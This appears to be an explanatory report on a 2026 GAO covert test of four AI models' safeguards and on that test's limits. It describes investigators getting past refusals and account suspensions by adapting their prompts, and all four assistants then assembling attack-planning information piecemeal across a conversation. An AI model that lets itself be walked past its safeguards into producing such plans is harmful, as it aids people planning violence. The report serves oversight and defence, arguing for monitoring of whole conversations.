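In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested the safeguards of four leading assistants, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, became public in November. All four assistants produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours. The safeguards responded in every case, by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible. The assistants assembled existing information in hours instead of weeks or months.

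The tests show that determined people could get past the safeguards of all four services, but not how often they would succeed. GAO tested each service once, on one of two topics, and identifies the services only by letter in its results, so readers can't rank them. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Neither topic involved the weapons that Anthropic's published filters cover, so the result for Claude does not contradict the company's own tests.

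*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises further limits from the full report. GAO could not verify every step of the plans, for reasons of safety and time, and the companies have changed their products since the spring. The companies largely replied that they were continuing to refine their safeguards, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) had already concluded that no generative AI system of the time was immune to misuse. Anthropic does not rely on refusals alone for the most severe risks, according to its System Card.

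Brinsa reports that the investigators' prepared prompts failed on all four services, and that the investigators succeeded only after adapting to the responses. Every service would therefore have scored well on a fixed test set. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the tests and judged that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy, but GAO assessed the conversations' combined output and found a viable plan. A filter that scores each response separately could miss such a plan, so a developer also needs to monitor whole conversations and accounts.
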